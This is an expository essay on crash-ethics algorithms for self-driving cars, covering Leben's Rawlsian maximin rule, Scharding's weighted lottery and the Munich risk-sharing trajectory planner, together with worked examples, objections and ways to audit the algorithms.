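| Straight ahead | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Left | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Right | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

Under Maximin+, the three trajectories tie again at 1 and no values are left to compare, so the car picks one at random and has a one-in-three chance of killing four people. Leximin eliminates the straight path because its next-lowest value is still 0. The car then chooses at random between killing the single pedestrian and killing the passenger.

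Leben switched from Maximin+ to leximin because Maximin+ can overlook an improvement that leaves nobody worse off. Suppose three people have survival chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 on one path, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 on another. The second person does better on the first path and nobody does worse, yet Maximin+ would choose between the paths at random. Leben proves that leximin always takes the better path in such cases. Under leximin, the number of people matters only when the harms being compared are exactly equal.

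### The rule in ordinary driving

Leben agrees with engineers that crashes with no safe way out are rare, but expects small adjustments to add up over millions of trips. To guide these adjustments, the book describes a landscape like a stretched rubber sheet, where the destination is a dip and each obstacle is a hill. The height of a hill reflects the chance of death for the worst-off person in a collision with that obstacle. The car follows the slope downwards, so it keeps further away from obstacles that are more dangerous to hit. The landscape adds the hills and the dip together, much as a cost function adds risk and progress, so Leben concedes that a strong enough pull from the destination could outweigh the harm.

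### Would people in the original position choose maximin?

Geoff Keeling, who has separately defended the use of trolley cases in this field, rejects the proposal in "Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles", a chapter in Müller's *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*. One of Keeling's objections concerns the step from the original position to maximin, and it runs roughly like this:

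- Rational people's preferences between gambles obey the standard axioms of decision theory. One of these, the Archimedean property, concerns three outcomes: a best, a middle and a worst. It requires that a gamble between the best and the worst beats the middle outcome for certain, provided the chance of the worst is small enough.
- Maximin breaks this axiom.
- Rational people in the original position would therefore not choose by maximin.

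In an invented example of the conflict, someone must choose between a guaranteed 70 per cent chance of survival and a gamble that gives a 69 per cent chance one time in a million and a 100 per cent chance otherwise. Maximin favours the guaranteed 70 per cent, however rare the bad result is.

The economist John Harsanyi made a related objection in 1975, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. A New Yorker is offered a dull, badly paid job at home and a much better one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, which might crash, so under maximin the New Yorker should take the dull job. Leben's algorithm avoids this absurd result because it compares chances of survival, and a tiny risk of a plane crash barely lowers them. But it doesn't account for how likely a person is to end up in each role. For someone equally likely to be any of the six people in the RISK version,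 going straight instead of hitting the truck raises the risk of death from 5 to 17 per cent, and it is hard to see why a self-interested person would choose that.

Keeling also questions what the people in Leben's version are bargaining over. Rawls's parties divide up primary goods, the things anyone needs whatever their aims. Survival is plausibly a primary good, but a probability of survival may not be. If it isn't, the parties are choosing between gambles, and Johan Gustafsson points out in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that Rawls did not recommend maximin for gambles with known odds. Gustafsson also argues that the parties would not choose Rawls's own principle for society either. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that Gustafsson treats a collective choice as if it were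 an individual one, which already favours utilitarianism. Their reply does little to help Leben, because his algorithm rests on what a single self-interested person would accept.

A better defence is that the veil hides the odds as well. Leben favours a "thick" veil, behind which people know almost nothing about their situation and so cannot work out the 17 and 5 per cent. But Leben's case for comparing the next-lowest values assumes that a person has an equal chance of being the next-worst-off. If people may use equal chances to break a tie, they could presumably use them from the start, which leads to the fewest-deaths rule. Leben denies that leximin involves calculating such odds, because odds would let many people's happiness outweigh one person's suffering. That explains why Leben dislikes the result, but it gives self-interested people only a weak reason to ignore the odds.

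Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, examine another argument that starts from self-interest and ignorance of one's position. This one concludes that cars should minimise harm. The veil of ignorance alone therefore does not settle which rule a car should follow, since much depends on what the people behind it are allowed to know.

### How much a small gain should count

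Keeling also objects that the algorithm gives too much weight to the worst-off person's claim. The argument depends on two premises: that large gains for others should sometimes outweigh a very small gain for the worst-off person, and that maximin never allows this.

The RISK version shows the problem if the passenger's chance of dying in the truck collision falls from 0.3 to 0.25. The worst-off person then has the same chance of survival whether the car goes straight ahead or to the right, so leximin compares the remaining people and the car hits the truck. If the passenger's risk rises to 0.251, the car drives towards the four pedestrians instead. This spares one person an extra risk of one in a thousand but raises expected deaths from about 0.25 to 1.0.

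Leben anticipated the complaint that his algorithm may let more people die. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a summary of the original article, reports his answer that this result seems less strange to someone who takes the veil of ignorance seriously, and that any moral rule produces odd results if followed consistently. The second point is true, but the odd results of Leben's rule include 700 extra deaths in a thousand emergencies, which the fewest-deaths rule would avoid.

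A designer who wants to favour the worst-off need not go as far as maximin. Buchak, in *Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends a middle position in which worse-off people count for more but everyone counts for something. In a simplified version, the car multiplies the worst-off person's risk by a number *k* and adds everyone else's risk unchanged:

- straight: 0.25 × *k* + 0.75
- right: 0.3 × *k*

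*k* must be above 15 for the car to brake straight ahead instead of hitting the truck. Someone who thinks the worst-off person should count three or even ten times as much as anyone else would still want the car to hit the truck.

Maximin itself would favour the truck if it applied to people's risk over years of traffic instead of to one crash, and if everyone were equally likely to be in each role.

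The case of the two motorcyclists is a problem for maximin too, because the car again hits the rider with the helmet. Leben dismisses the worry about incentives as silly. On fairness, Leben replies that the program does not aim at anyone and only selects the option with the higher minimum chance of survival, and adds that a rule people would choose from the original position is fair by definition. That last reply works only if people would choose maximin there, which Keeling disputes.

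Other designs derive different rules from Rawls. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) proposes that, when a collision is imminent and unavoidable, the expected harm should ideally be equal for all road users involved, and that the car must still obey the traffic code. The worst-off term in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) limits the greatest possible harm regardless of its probability, whereas Leben compares chances of survival.

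### When the estimates are slightly wrong

Because the outcome depends on one person's estimated risk, a small error can reverse it. In the RISK version, the car goes straight because the highest risk to anyone on that path is 0.25, compared with 0.3 if it hits the truck. If the car overestimated a single pedestrian's risk as 0.31, it would hit the truck instead. The same error would raise the total risk for the straight path from 1.0 to 1.06, so a car following the fewest-deaths rule would still hit the truck.

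Errors of this kind become more likely as a group grows. Suppose each pedestrian's estimate has an independent 10 per cent chance of being 0.06 too high. The chance that at least one of the four is too high is then

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

so the car would depart from its own rule in about a third of such emergencies. Here the mistake would happen to lower the expected number of deaths, but a designer cannot count on that.

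*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* gives an example with even smaller numbers. A car can hit four pedestrians, who would each have a 5 per cent chance of survival, or a wall, which would leave its passenger a 1 per cent chance. Under maximin, it hits the pedestrians. If the two percentages are swapped, it hits the wall. A car probably cannot tell these chances apart in the last second before impact. A designer could treat differences below some margin as ties and use leximin to count the people affected, but would then have to justify the size of the margin.

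### Checking the rule from outside

An inspector with the survival estimates for every trajectory, including those the car rejected, could check the car's choice by hand. The estimates are harder to check. The inspector would need the crash data behind them, a record of whether age was used, and evidence that predicted survival matches survival in real crashes.

The inspector would also need the exact rule for breaking ties. Keeling read the 2017 article as describing leximin, while Leben later said that it set aside all tied values. In the CERTAIN version, only one of these procedures allows the car to drive into four people. If a tie ends in a random choice, the car also has to store the result of the draw. For ordinary driving, the inspector would need to know how much weight the car gives to reaching its goal relative to avoiding harm.

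Simulating the RISK version can tell several rules apart in one run. A car that minimizes deaths hits the truck, one that puts its passenger first turns left, and one that follows maximin brakes straight ahead. A car that always brakes in its lane would do the same as the maximin car, so the tester should run the scene again with the passenger's risk from hitting the truck lowered to 0.2. The maximin car would then hit the truck, while the car that always brakes would still go straight.

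## Choosing at random: Scharding's weighted lottery and the experiments on chance

Leben's algorithm chooses at random only when the options are still tied after every comparison. Other philosophers think a fair choice can involve chance even when one option clearly saves more people. They developed the idea for cases where a rescuer has only one boat or one dose of medicine, and Scharding applied it to self-driving cars.

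### Taurek's coin

Suppose a rescuer can save either five strangers or one other stranger. The philosopher John Taurek argued in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) that the rescuer doesn't have to save the five, though most people would do so without much thought. Barnett's *Save the Five* (2021) presents Taurek's essay as a challenge to justify the importance of numbers in ethics.

Taurek called the single person David. According to the summary in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases* (Saunders, 2009), he argued that nobody in either group suffers anything worse than one death. The death of the five would be worse for each of them, and David's death would be worse for David, but Taurek thought there was no neutral standpoint from which either result was simply worse. The rescuer may therefore save either group, and tossing a coin is fair because it gives everyone the same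 chance. The philosopher Ben Bradley calls the principle that seems to lie behind the coin toss "Equal Greatest Chance", under which each person should have the highest chance of survival that everyone else can have too.

In the CERTAIN version of the scenario with the four pedestrians, this principle gives each of the three paths a 1/3 chance of being chosen. Each of the six people then has a 2/3 chance of surviving. These odds would be the same with forty pedestrians in the road instead of four, and many people disagree with Taurek on this point.

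### Giving larger groups better odds

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon objected to Taurek's coin toss on his own ground, respect for individuals. *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* (Adams, 2020) sets out the objection. A rescuer facing one person on each side tosses a coin. If a second person then turns up on one side, the rescuer still tosses a coin, as if the newcomer were not there. Always saving the larger group has a similar fault, because when three people are on one side and one is on the other, a second person joining the smaller side changes nothing.

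Jens Timmermann proposed a way round this in *The individualist lottery* (2004). Every person gets one ticket, and the rescuer saves the winner together with anyone else in the winner's group. With one person against two, the chances are 1/3 and 2/3. The larger group has a better chance because it holds more tickets, and nobody has to add up the value of lives. A weighted lottery produces the same odds by giving each group a chance in proportion to its size. Saunders shows that each additional person then changes the odds, which move from 50:50 to 67:33 when a second person joins one side, to 75:25 when a third does, and to 60:40 when someone then joins the smaller side.

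Iwao Hirose criticised such lotteries in *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* (2007). Saunders reports one of Hirose's objections, that the same reasoning can be used to choose whom to abandon. If the rescuer draws a ticket for the person to abandon, and that person's companions share their fate, the larger group is more likely to be abandoned. Saunders answers with a draw in stages, for a case in which A is alone and B and C are together.

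1. Draw one of the three to leave behind, with equal chances.
2. If the draw picks A, there is no conflict left, so save B and C.
3. If it picks B or C, toss a coin between A and the one who remains.
4. If A loses the toss, save the winner's companion as well, since this costs A nothing.

Without the last step, there is a 1/3 chance of saving A, a 1/3 chance of saving B and C together, a 1/6 chance of saving only B, and a 1/6 chance of saving only C. The last step changes this to 1/3 for A and 2/3 for the pair, the same odds as in the weighted lottery. Saunders concludes that the weighted lottery is fair because the procedure gives everyone equal consideration and departs from the draw only when someone gains and nobody loses.

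Robert Huseby disagrees in *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (2011). He thinks the defences of Timmermann's lottery fail unless they rely on the view that outcomes are what matter, and that people who reject that view should toss a coin. Taurek could accept Saunders's last step, though, since it is better for one person and worse for no one.

### Scharding's argument

Scharding compares four algorithms: kill fewer people, protect passengers, equal concern for survival, and recognise everyone's interests. The comparison turns on what Scharding calls the new trolley problem. It seems wrong to kill a smaller group to spare a larger one "based on numbers alone", and the problem is to explain why. Scharding's explanation is that such a killing disrespects the humanity of the people in the smaller group. The idea is Kantian: a person is always an end and never merely a means. Spelled out,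 the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone in danger has an interest in surviving, and these interests are equally important.
2. If the car decides by numbers alone, the interests of the people in the smaller group have no influence on the result.
3. Killing people by a procedure in which their interests have no influence disrespects their humanity.
4. It is therefore unethical to kill the smaller group on the basis of numbers alone.
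5. In a weighted lottery, each person's interest raises the odds of the options that would save them.
6. A car that uses such a lottery therefore respects even the people it kills.

The second premise is the easiest to attack. A car that minimises deaths does count the single pedestrian as one person. In the CERTAIN version, that pedestrian also affects what the car does, because if nobody were standing on the left, the car would steer left and everyone would live. For the premise to hold, Scharding would have to mean that an interest has influence only if it gives its owner some chance of being spared.

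On that reading, the argument is strongest when the truck is absent and the car can only hit the four or the one. The fewest-deaths rule would then kill the single pedestrian every time, while a weighted lottery would spare that person one time in five. A critic could still reply that being counted and outnumbered is not disrespectful. The main dispute is whether respect requires giving each person a chance of being spared or only counting each person fairly, and an appeal to humanity does not settle it.

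### The lottery in the CERTAIN version

Scharding's lottery starts by giving each of the six people a share of 1/6. Each person is safe on two of the three paths, so each share splits into two halves of 1/12.

| Person | Straight ahead | Left | Right, into the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pedestrians, 1/6 each | 0 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| Single pedestrian | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Passenger | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
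| Chance of the path | 2/12 = 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

The expected number of deaths is

1/6 × 4 + 5/12 × 1 + 5/12 × 1 = 1.5

The next table compares this lottery with the equal draw and with a car that minimizes deaths and tosses a coin to break the tie between left and right.

| Rule | Survival of each of the four | Survival of the single pedestrian | Survival of the passenger | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
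| Fewest deaths, coin for the tie | 100% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Scharding's lottery | 83% | 58% | 58% | 1.5 |
| Equal three-way lottery | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2 |

Scharding says that the algorithm will probably kill fewer people, and in this case it does so five times out of six. Compared with the fewest-deaths car, it raises two people's chances of survival by about 8 percentage points each and lowers four people's by about 17 points each. That is a lot of added risk for a small gain in fairness. The gain would be larger if the fewest-deaths car always broke its tie against the same person, but a designer can fix that by having the car break the tie at random, which causes no extra deaths.

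### Why the odds depend on the method

Splitting each share in half is one way to handle people whom more than one path would save, and Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024) discuss two others in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*.

The first repeats Timmermann's draw. After picking one person, the car discards any path that would kill them, picks another person from those it could still save, and continues until one path remains. For example, if the car picks the single pedestrian first, it can't go left. It then picks one of the four pedestrians with probability 4/5 and goes right, or picks the passenger with probability 1/5 and goes straight. Overall, the car goes left with probability 7/15, right with 7/15 and straight with 1/15, so the expected number of deaths is 1.2.

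Gerard Vong's method keeps the shares but divides each person's share unequally among the options that would save them. Most of it goes to the options that would also save many others whose fate can differ from that person's. In the CERTAIN version, this method produces the same odds as the repeated draw.

Vong designed it because equal splitting can go badly wrong. Hausman (2022), in *Constrained Fairness in Distribution*, discusses Vong's example of 1,000 people and three possible rescues, two that save 500 people each and one that saves 998. Equal splitting gives the 998 slightly less than an even chance. Vong's method gives them about 96 per cent, but leaves the other two people with only about 2 per cent each. Hausman doubts that any one formula can strike the right balance in every context, and would save the 998 without a lottery if their lives were at stake. Tank and colleagues add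 that any lottery in which each person has equal influence will, in some cases, give a smaller group better odds than a larger one.

A car adds a practical difficulty, because its planner may generate many trajectories that differ by only a few centimetres. Suppose it lists two variants of the left path in the CERTAIN version. If people divide their shares equally among all the trajectories that save them, the two left paths together get 56 per cent, the right path 31 per cent and the straight path 14 per cent. The single pedestrian's chance of dying rises from 42 to 56 per cent only because the left path was listed twice. The software would have to group trajectories by the people they endanger before assigning shares.

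The lottery also needs an extra assumption in the RISK version, because Scharding's argument concerns crashes in which someone is certain to die. If each person's share goes to the paths on which they are in no danger, the odds stay at 1/6, 5/12 and 5/12. Expected deaths are then 0.625, compared with 0.3 for a car that always hits the truck. The lottery also leaves the worst-off person with slightly worse prospects. Under the lottery that person is the single pedestrian, with a 67 per cent chance of survival, while under the fewest-deaths rule it is the passenger, with 70 per cent. Nobody can complain that the fewest-deaths rule gave them no chance, because the crash itself is uncertain.

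### What people choose when chance is an option

Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, which is vaguer than a lottery. A car can treat men and women equally by ignoring sex and then save the larger group, without choosing at random.

Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked directly about random choice in three studies with 935 people. In the first, students at a German university earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. Some then had to decide whether one other person or two others would lose their earnings, or let a computer choose with equal odds. The losses were hypothetical for 52 of the deciders and real for the other 50.

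| Choice | Hypothetical | Real money |
|---|---|---|
| Take from one, spare two | 55.8% | 48% |
| Let the computer draw | 34.6% | 46% |

Bodenschatz and colleagues read this as a sign that people favour chance more when the consequences are real. But the groups were small, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the share who randomised overlap (22 to 49 per cent and 32 to 61 per cent), so the difference could easily be luck. The result still shows that a substantial minority will leave such a choice to a draw, even when this leaves others worse off.

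Perhaps these people only wanted to avoid a decision. They couldn't have expected to avoid knowing the result, because the instructions said they would learn who had lost. In the second study, 72 other students divided 100 points between the three choices according to how moral they were. Half gave the most points to randomising, and 45.8 per cent gave the most to sparing the two. Bodenschatz and colleagues conclude that moral conviction motivated the random choices in the first study. The ratings make that plausible, but they come from different people, so we can't tell from them why the first participants randomised.

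The third study used an online sample in the United States. Participants considered an empty self-driving car that had to kill one pedestrian on one pavement, kill two on the other, or choose between these outcomes at random with equal odds. Of the 389 people who passed the attention checks, 67.6 per cent would have the car kill the one and 30.6 per cent would have it choose at random. A separate group of 372 people considered a hospital algorithm that could save a 50-year-old with a 75 per cent chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85 per cent chance, and 51.1 per cent preferred a random choice. People seem to favour chance most when they can't easily tell which outcome is better.

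Participants in these studies could not choose a weighted lottery. With one person against two, Scharding's lottery would give the two a 2/3 chance of being saved and the one a 1/3 chance, and some of those who rejected an even draw might have accepted that. Two thirds of participants would kill one person to save two, which also counts against Scharding's starting intuition, at least as a description of what most people think.

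Random choice was more popular in Rafiee's Australian survey, though participants there also knew who had broken the law. In November 2024, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel registered a further experiment on the preference for randomising (*Ends versus Means*, 2024). It extends their earlier work, which presents each dilemma in one version where saving more people conflicts with a moral duty and another where the two agree.

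None of the three studies by Bodenschatz and colleagues put participants themselves in danger. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* suggests that a random choice might suit buyers who approve of cars that minimise deaths but don't want to own one that is certain to sacrifice them. If a car had to choose between its passenger and four pedestrians, a weighted lottery would give the passenger a one-in-five chance of being spared instead of none. In the CERTAIN version the passenger gains only 8 percentage points, which may not persuade many people to buy such a car.

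### Deaths that another rule would avoid

In a thousand emergencies like the CERTAIN version, Scharding's lottery would cause about 500 more deaths than the fewest-deaths rule. Defenders can follow Taurek and deny that more deaths are worse, or they can accept that they are worse but hold that fairness is sometimes worth the extra deaths. Saunders leaves both answers open, and allows that the good of saving more people may override fairness.

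Hirose's most dramatic complaint is that a lottery could save one person and abandon a million. The odds make such a result very rare, and in the road scenario they also limit the average cost. With *n* pedestrians ahead instead of four, the car goes straight with probability 1/(*n* + 2), and the expected number of deaths is

(2*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Under the weighted lottery, the expected number of deaths stays below 2 however large *n* becomes. With 50 pedestrians it is 1.94, compared with 17.3 for the equal three-way draw. The weighted lottery therefore adds at most one expected death per emergency, but it will occasionally result in a crash that kills everyone in the crowd.

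Scanlon's reason for preferring the larger number seems more damaging. If chance has already decided who is in which group, he sees no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". Saunders illustrates this with five people on a sinking ship, four of whom happen to reach a lifeboat while the fifth, David, is left in the water. Before the wreck, everyone has an 80 per cent chance of survival if rescuers always save the four, but only 68 per cent if they hold a weighted lottery, so all five would vote against the lottery. The case changes if David is a fisherman who always sails alone and the others always sail together, because he never has a chance of being in the larger group.

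Traffic resembles the lifeboat case more than the fisherman case, because most people ride, walk alone and walk in company at different times. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people in the CERTAIN version would have an 83 per cent chance of surviving under the fewest-deaths rule, 75 per cent under Scharding's lottery and 67 per cent under the equal draw. A person who nearly always walks alone could still object, but Saunders points out that they may be in a larger group when they need rescue from a fire, and so may gain overall from a general policy of saving more people.

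A more limited use of chance avoids most of these deaths. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor argues that numbers count but that tossing a coin may be worth more than saving one extra life when the groups are almost equal, such as 1,000,000 and 1,000,001. Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, likewise finds that the usual arguments justify random allocation in fewer cases than their proponents claim. For a car, the obvious time to choose at random is when the options are tied, or differ by too little for its sensors to measure.

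### Drawing lots in a changing scene

Random behaviour could also make the car harder for others to anticipate. If every self-driving car braked in its lane, a pedestrian would know to jump sideways and a driver behind would know to brake. With a lottery, neither would know what the car was going to do. This probably matters little in the last second before a crash, when few people have time to react, and the car would draw lots only when every path is likely to kill someone. Drawing lots in ordinary traffic would be a serious fault.

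The timing of the draw matters too. A planner recalculates the car's path several times a second. If it drew again each time, the car might start left, then turn right, and hit more people than it would have on either path. The planner therefore has to draw once and keep the result, but the car may detect another person after the draw.

Adams shows that this creates a moral problem as well as a technical one. A rescuer sees one person on a rock and two on another, draws with odds of 1/3 to 2/3, and the lone person wins. On the way, the rescuer notices a third person on the second rock and draws again with odds of 1/4 to 3/4, and this time the larger group wins. Then one more person comes into view on each rock, making two against four. Those are the proportions of the first draw, so if a correctly weighted draw must stand, the rescuer has to turn back to the first rock. Adams argues that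 the two new people can't reverse the decision, because they are equally important and there is one on each rock.

Timmermann's lottery avoids this objection because newly discovered people need tickets, which always requires another draw. A car has no time for many draws. One compromise would be to draw a single number between 0 and 1 and apply it to the updated odds, so that the car changes path only if the number lies close to a boundary. Adams's reversal could still happen, but less often. Once a swerve has begun, the tyres may not have the grip to undo it, and anyone the car detects after that point gets no share in the lottery.

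### Responsibility and the law

A manufacturer cannot excuse a death by saying that the computer picked the victim at random, because the manufacturer chose to use a lottery, set its odds and decided when it would apply. If it installs Scharding's lottery, it knows that its cars will drive into the four pedestrians about 167 times in a thousand such emergencies. It has to defend that number just as it would defend a weight in a cost function.

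The legal position is less clear. Bodenschatz and colleagues note that several countries prohibit discrimination and offsetting lives against each other. An equal draw fits such bans fairly well, since it considers neither personal characteristics nor the number of people in each group. A weighted lottery gives a larger group better odds, so a court might regard it as a milder form of offsetting.

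### Building and auditing the draw

No carmaker or robotaxi operator has publicly described a car that chooses between victims by lottery. The software would be simple to write, but an investigator could learn almost nothing about it from one crash. A car programmed to minimize deaths has broken its rule if it drives into the four pedestrians in the CERTAIN version, but a car using Scharding's lottery could take any of the three paths and still be following its rule.

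Bodenschatz and colleagues suggest that people affected by the choice, or impartial third parties, could verify it through the program code, and that distributed ledgers, which are shared records that no single party can alter unnoticed, could make it traceable. One workable design has these steps:

1. Before each trip, a hardware source of randomness, such as electrical noise, produces a long secret number called the seed.
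2. The car sends an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the seed, but it would no longer match if anyone replaced the seed later.
3. In an emergency, the car combines the seed with a counter to calculate a number between 0 and 1. Below 5/12 it steers left, from 5/12 to 10/12 it steers right, and above that it goes straight.
4. The car stores the counter, the people and paths it detected, the odds and its choice.
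5. After a crash, an investigator checks the seed against the fingerprint and replays the calculation, which must give the same path.

The secret seed stops outsiders from predicting the draw, and the fingerprint stops the company from making up a different seed afterwards to get the result it wants. The counter prevents the software from drawing repeatedly until the passenger wins.

A successful replay proves that the draw was not rigged, but the odds may still have been wrong. If the car had detected only two of the four pedestrians, it would have given the straight path a chance of 1/4 instead of 1/6, and the replay would reproduce that mistake. The investigator also needs the raw sensor data to check who was there.

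An inspector with access to the software could test the odds by simulating the same emergency many times, with a new random seed each time. Some differences show up quickly. In the CERTAIN version, a fewest-deaths car never goes straight, while a car with Scharding's lottery does so one time in six. With the lottery car, 17 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it go straight at least once.

A slight bias takes more runs to detect. If a manufacturer secretly favoured passengers by making the car steer left half the time instead of 5/12 of the time, a test would need about 280 runs to catch the bias 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flag an unbiased car no more than 5 per cent of the time. A simulator can easily do that many runs, but real crashes of this kind are much too rare to provide enough data.

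## Sharing risk in every manoeuvre: the Munich trajectory planner

Cars in ordinary traffic constantly face choices such as whether to pass closer to a cyclist or to a truck. Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich based their 2021 argument on these choices rather than on rare crashes that force a car to pick a victim. They cite a 2014 Google patent that describes how a self-driving car could adjust its position within its lane to reduce its own risk. They worry that manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour the people inside the car.

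They compare this to bull bars, metal frames that some owners mount on the front of a vehicle. Bull bars increase the danger to pedestrians and cyclists, and the European Union banned them. Driving slightly closer to cyclists could have a similar effect, but an inspector can't see it by looking at the car.

The team's answer draws on the ethics of risk, the study of what chances of harm people may impose on one another. This approach applies on a quiet street as well as in the last second before a crash. Each rule the team considered gave bad results in some cases when used alone, so they proposed combining several rules in a weighted sum. They turned the proposal into a working planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2022 preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023.

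### From candidate paths to a risk for each person

At every time step, the planner does the following:

1. It generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. It sorts them into four levels: physically impossible, heading for a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best level that contains any.
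4. It follows the cheapest one for a single time step, then starts again.

The risk estimate begins with a neural network that predicts where each road user will be at each moment. Each prediction is a two-dimensional bell curve centred on the most likely position, and the curve is wider when the prediction is less certain. The probability of a collision is the share of the curve that overlaps the space the car plans to occupy. The estimate accounts for uncertainty about where road users will go, but not for sensor errors.

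Harm depends on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. For a road user A hit by B, with masses *m*, speeds *v* and an angle α between their directions, the change is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The planner converts this into a harm between 0 and 1:

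H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

The team estimated the three coefficients from US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The coefficient c_area reflects which part of a vehicle takes the impact. H is the probability of an injury of grade 3 (serious) or higher on a medical scale that goes up to 6. A crash that almost certainly causes a serious but survivable injury can therefore score nearly as high as one that almost certainly kills. The team intended this because they did not want to decide whether death is always worse than a lifelong disability.

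The crash records also made impacts on the driver's side look worse than identical impacts on the passenger side, because the driver's seat is always occupied and the others often aren't. A planner that learned this would have slightly favoured hitting other cars on the passenger side, so the team treated both sides alike.

The planner multiplies probability by harm to get each person's risk at each moment, then keeps only the highest value along the trajectory. A long, close pass can therefore count the same as a brief one with the same peak risk.

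### Five principles and their formulas

Four of the planner's principles are terms in the cost function. In the table, *n* is the number of road users the car has detected, *R* is a person's risk and *H* is the harm that person would suffer in a collision.

| Principle | Term |
|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n |
| Equal treatment | J_E = the average difference in risk between two people, over all possible pairs |
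| Priority for the worst-off | J_M = (the largest H)^γ, with γ at least 1 |
| Responsibility | J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, with each *r* from 0 to just below 1 |

Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis, combines them as

risk cost = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − (w_B / n) × J_R

The thesis also shows why no term should be used alone. A planner that only minimised total risk would give one person a 50 per cent chance of the worst possible harm to spare two people a 50 per cent chance each of a harm of 0.6. One that only applied equal treatment would choose two certain deaths over a 10 per cent chance that one person suffers a harm of 0.1. The worst-off term ignores probability, so in an example from Geisslinger and colleagues, a planner that used only this term would let a whole crowd suffer a certain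 harm of 0.99 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of one death.

The responsibility term makes a person's risk count for less if they caused the danger. The planner works out the area each road user could reach while obeying traffic law. If a cyclist could only collide with the car by leaving that area, the cyclist gets a higher *r*. Motorised road users get a small *r* whatever they do, because heavy, fast vehicles bring more danger into traffic. The team doesn't list values for particular offences.

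The thesis corrects a flaw in this term. The 2022 formula subtracted w_B × J_R without dividing by *n*, although J_B includes that division. With six people in view, anyone with an *r* above 1/6 would have had a negative weight in these two terms, which would have rewarded the car for endangering them. The preprint said that the formula ruled this out. Auditors of such a planner therefore have to check the algebra as well as the stated principle.

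The fifth principle is the maximum acceptable risk, a limit called R_max. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind the cyclist, however much time it loses. As long as some trajectory stays below the limit, the planner weighs risk against comfort and progress. Otherwise, it considers only risk. The planner uses weights to make every trade-off between people, rather than ranking the principles in a strict order.

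### The weights in the four-pedestrian scenario

The RISK version gives each person's chance of dying, but the planner needs that chance split into probability and harm. Since the car can't stop in time, we assume it is certain to hit whoever is in its path and use the chance of death as the harm. With six people and γ set to 1, the terms are as follows.

| Trajectory | Total risk, J_B | Equal treatment, J_E | Worst-off, J_M | Cost with equal weights of 1/3 |
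|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, braking | 0.167 | 0.133 | 0.25 | 0.183 |
| Left | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| Right, into the truck | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.30 | 0.150 |

The car hits the truck. Only the worst-off term favours braking straight ahead, towards the four pedestrians, as Leben's maximin did. If a designer divides the remaining weight evenly between total risk and equal treatment, the weight on the worst-off term, w_M, has to exceed 0.6 before the car does this.

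The thesis describes the exponent γ as an empirical factor that brings the worst-off term into the same range as the others. Raising γ from 1 to 2 also moves this threshold from 0.6 to about 0.73, so the choice of γ influences who gets hit.

More strangely, people who are in no danger can change the car's choice. J_B and J_E are averages, so they shrink when the car detects more bystanders, while J_M stays the same. If 33 more people were standing safely on the pavement, the car with equal weights would stop choosing the truck and drive at the four pedestrians. The team averaged the terms so that their range would not depend on the number of road users, but this lets bystanders influence the decision in a way that is hard to defend.

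### The simulation test

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* compares three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems. Some scenarios come from recordings of real traffic, and others were invented to be dangerous. The ethical planner used equal weights, the selfish planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and the standard planner ignored risk. The team left responsibility out of the test because the simulated traffic followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

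Most risks were close to zero, so the team compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The self-driving car faced about the same or slightly more risk under the ethical planner than under the selfish one. Other road users faced clearly less. Risk fell most for pedestrians and cyclists, but it remained higher than the car's because a collision hurts them more.

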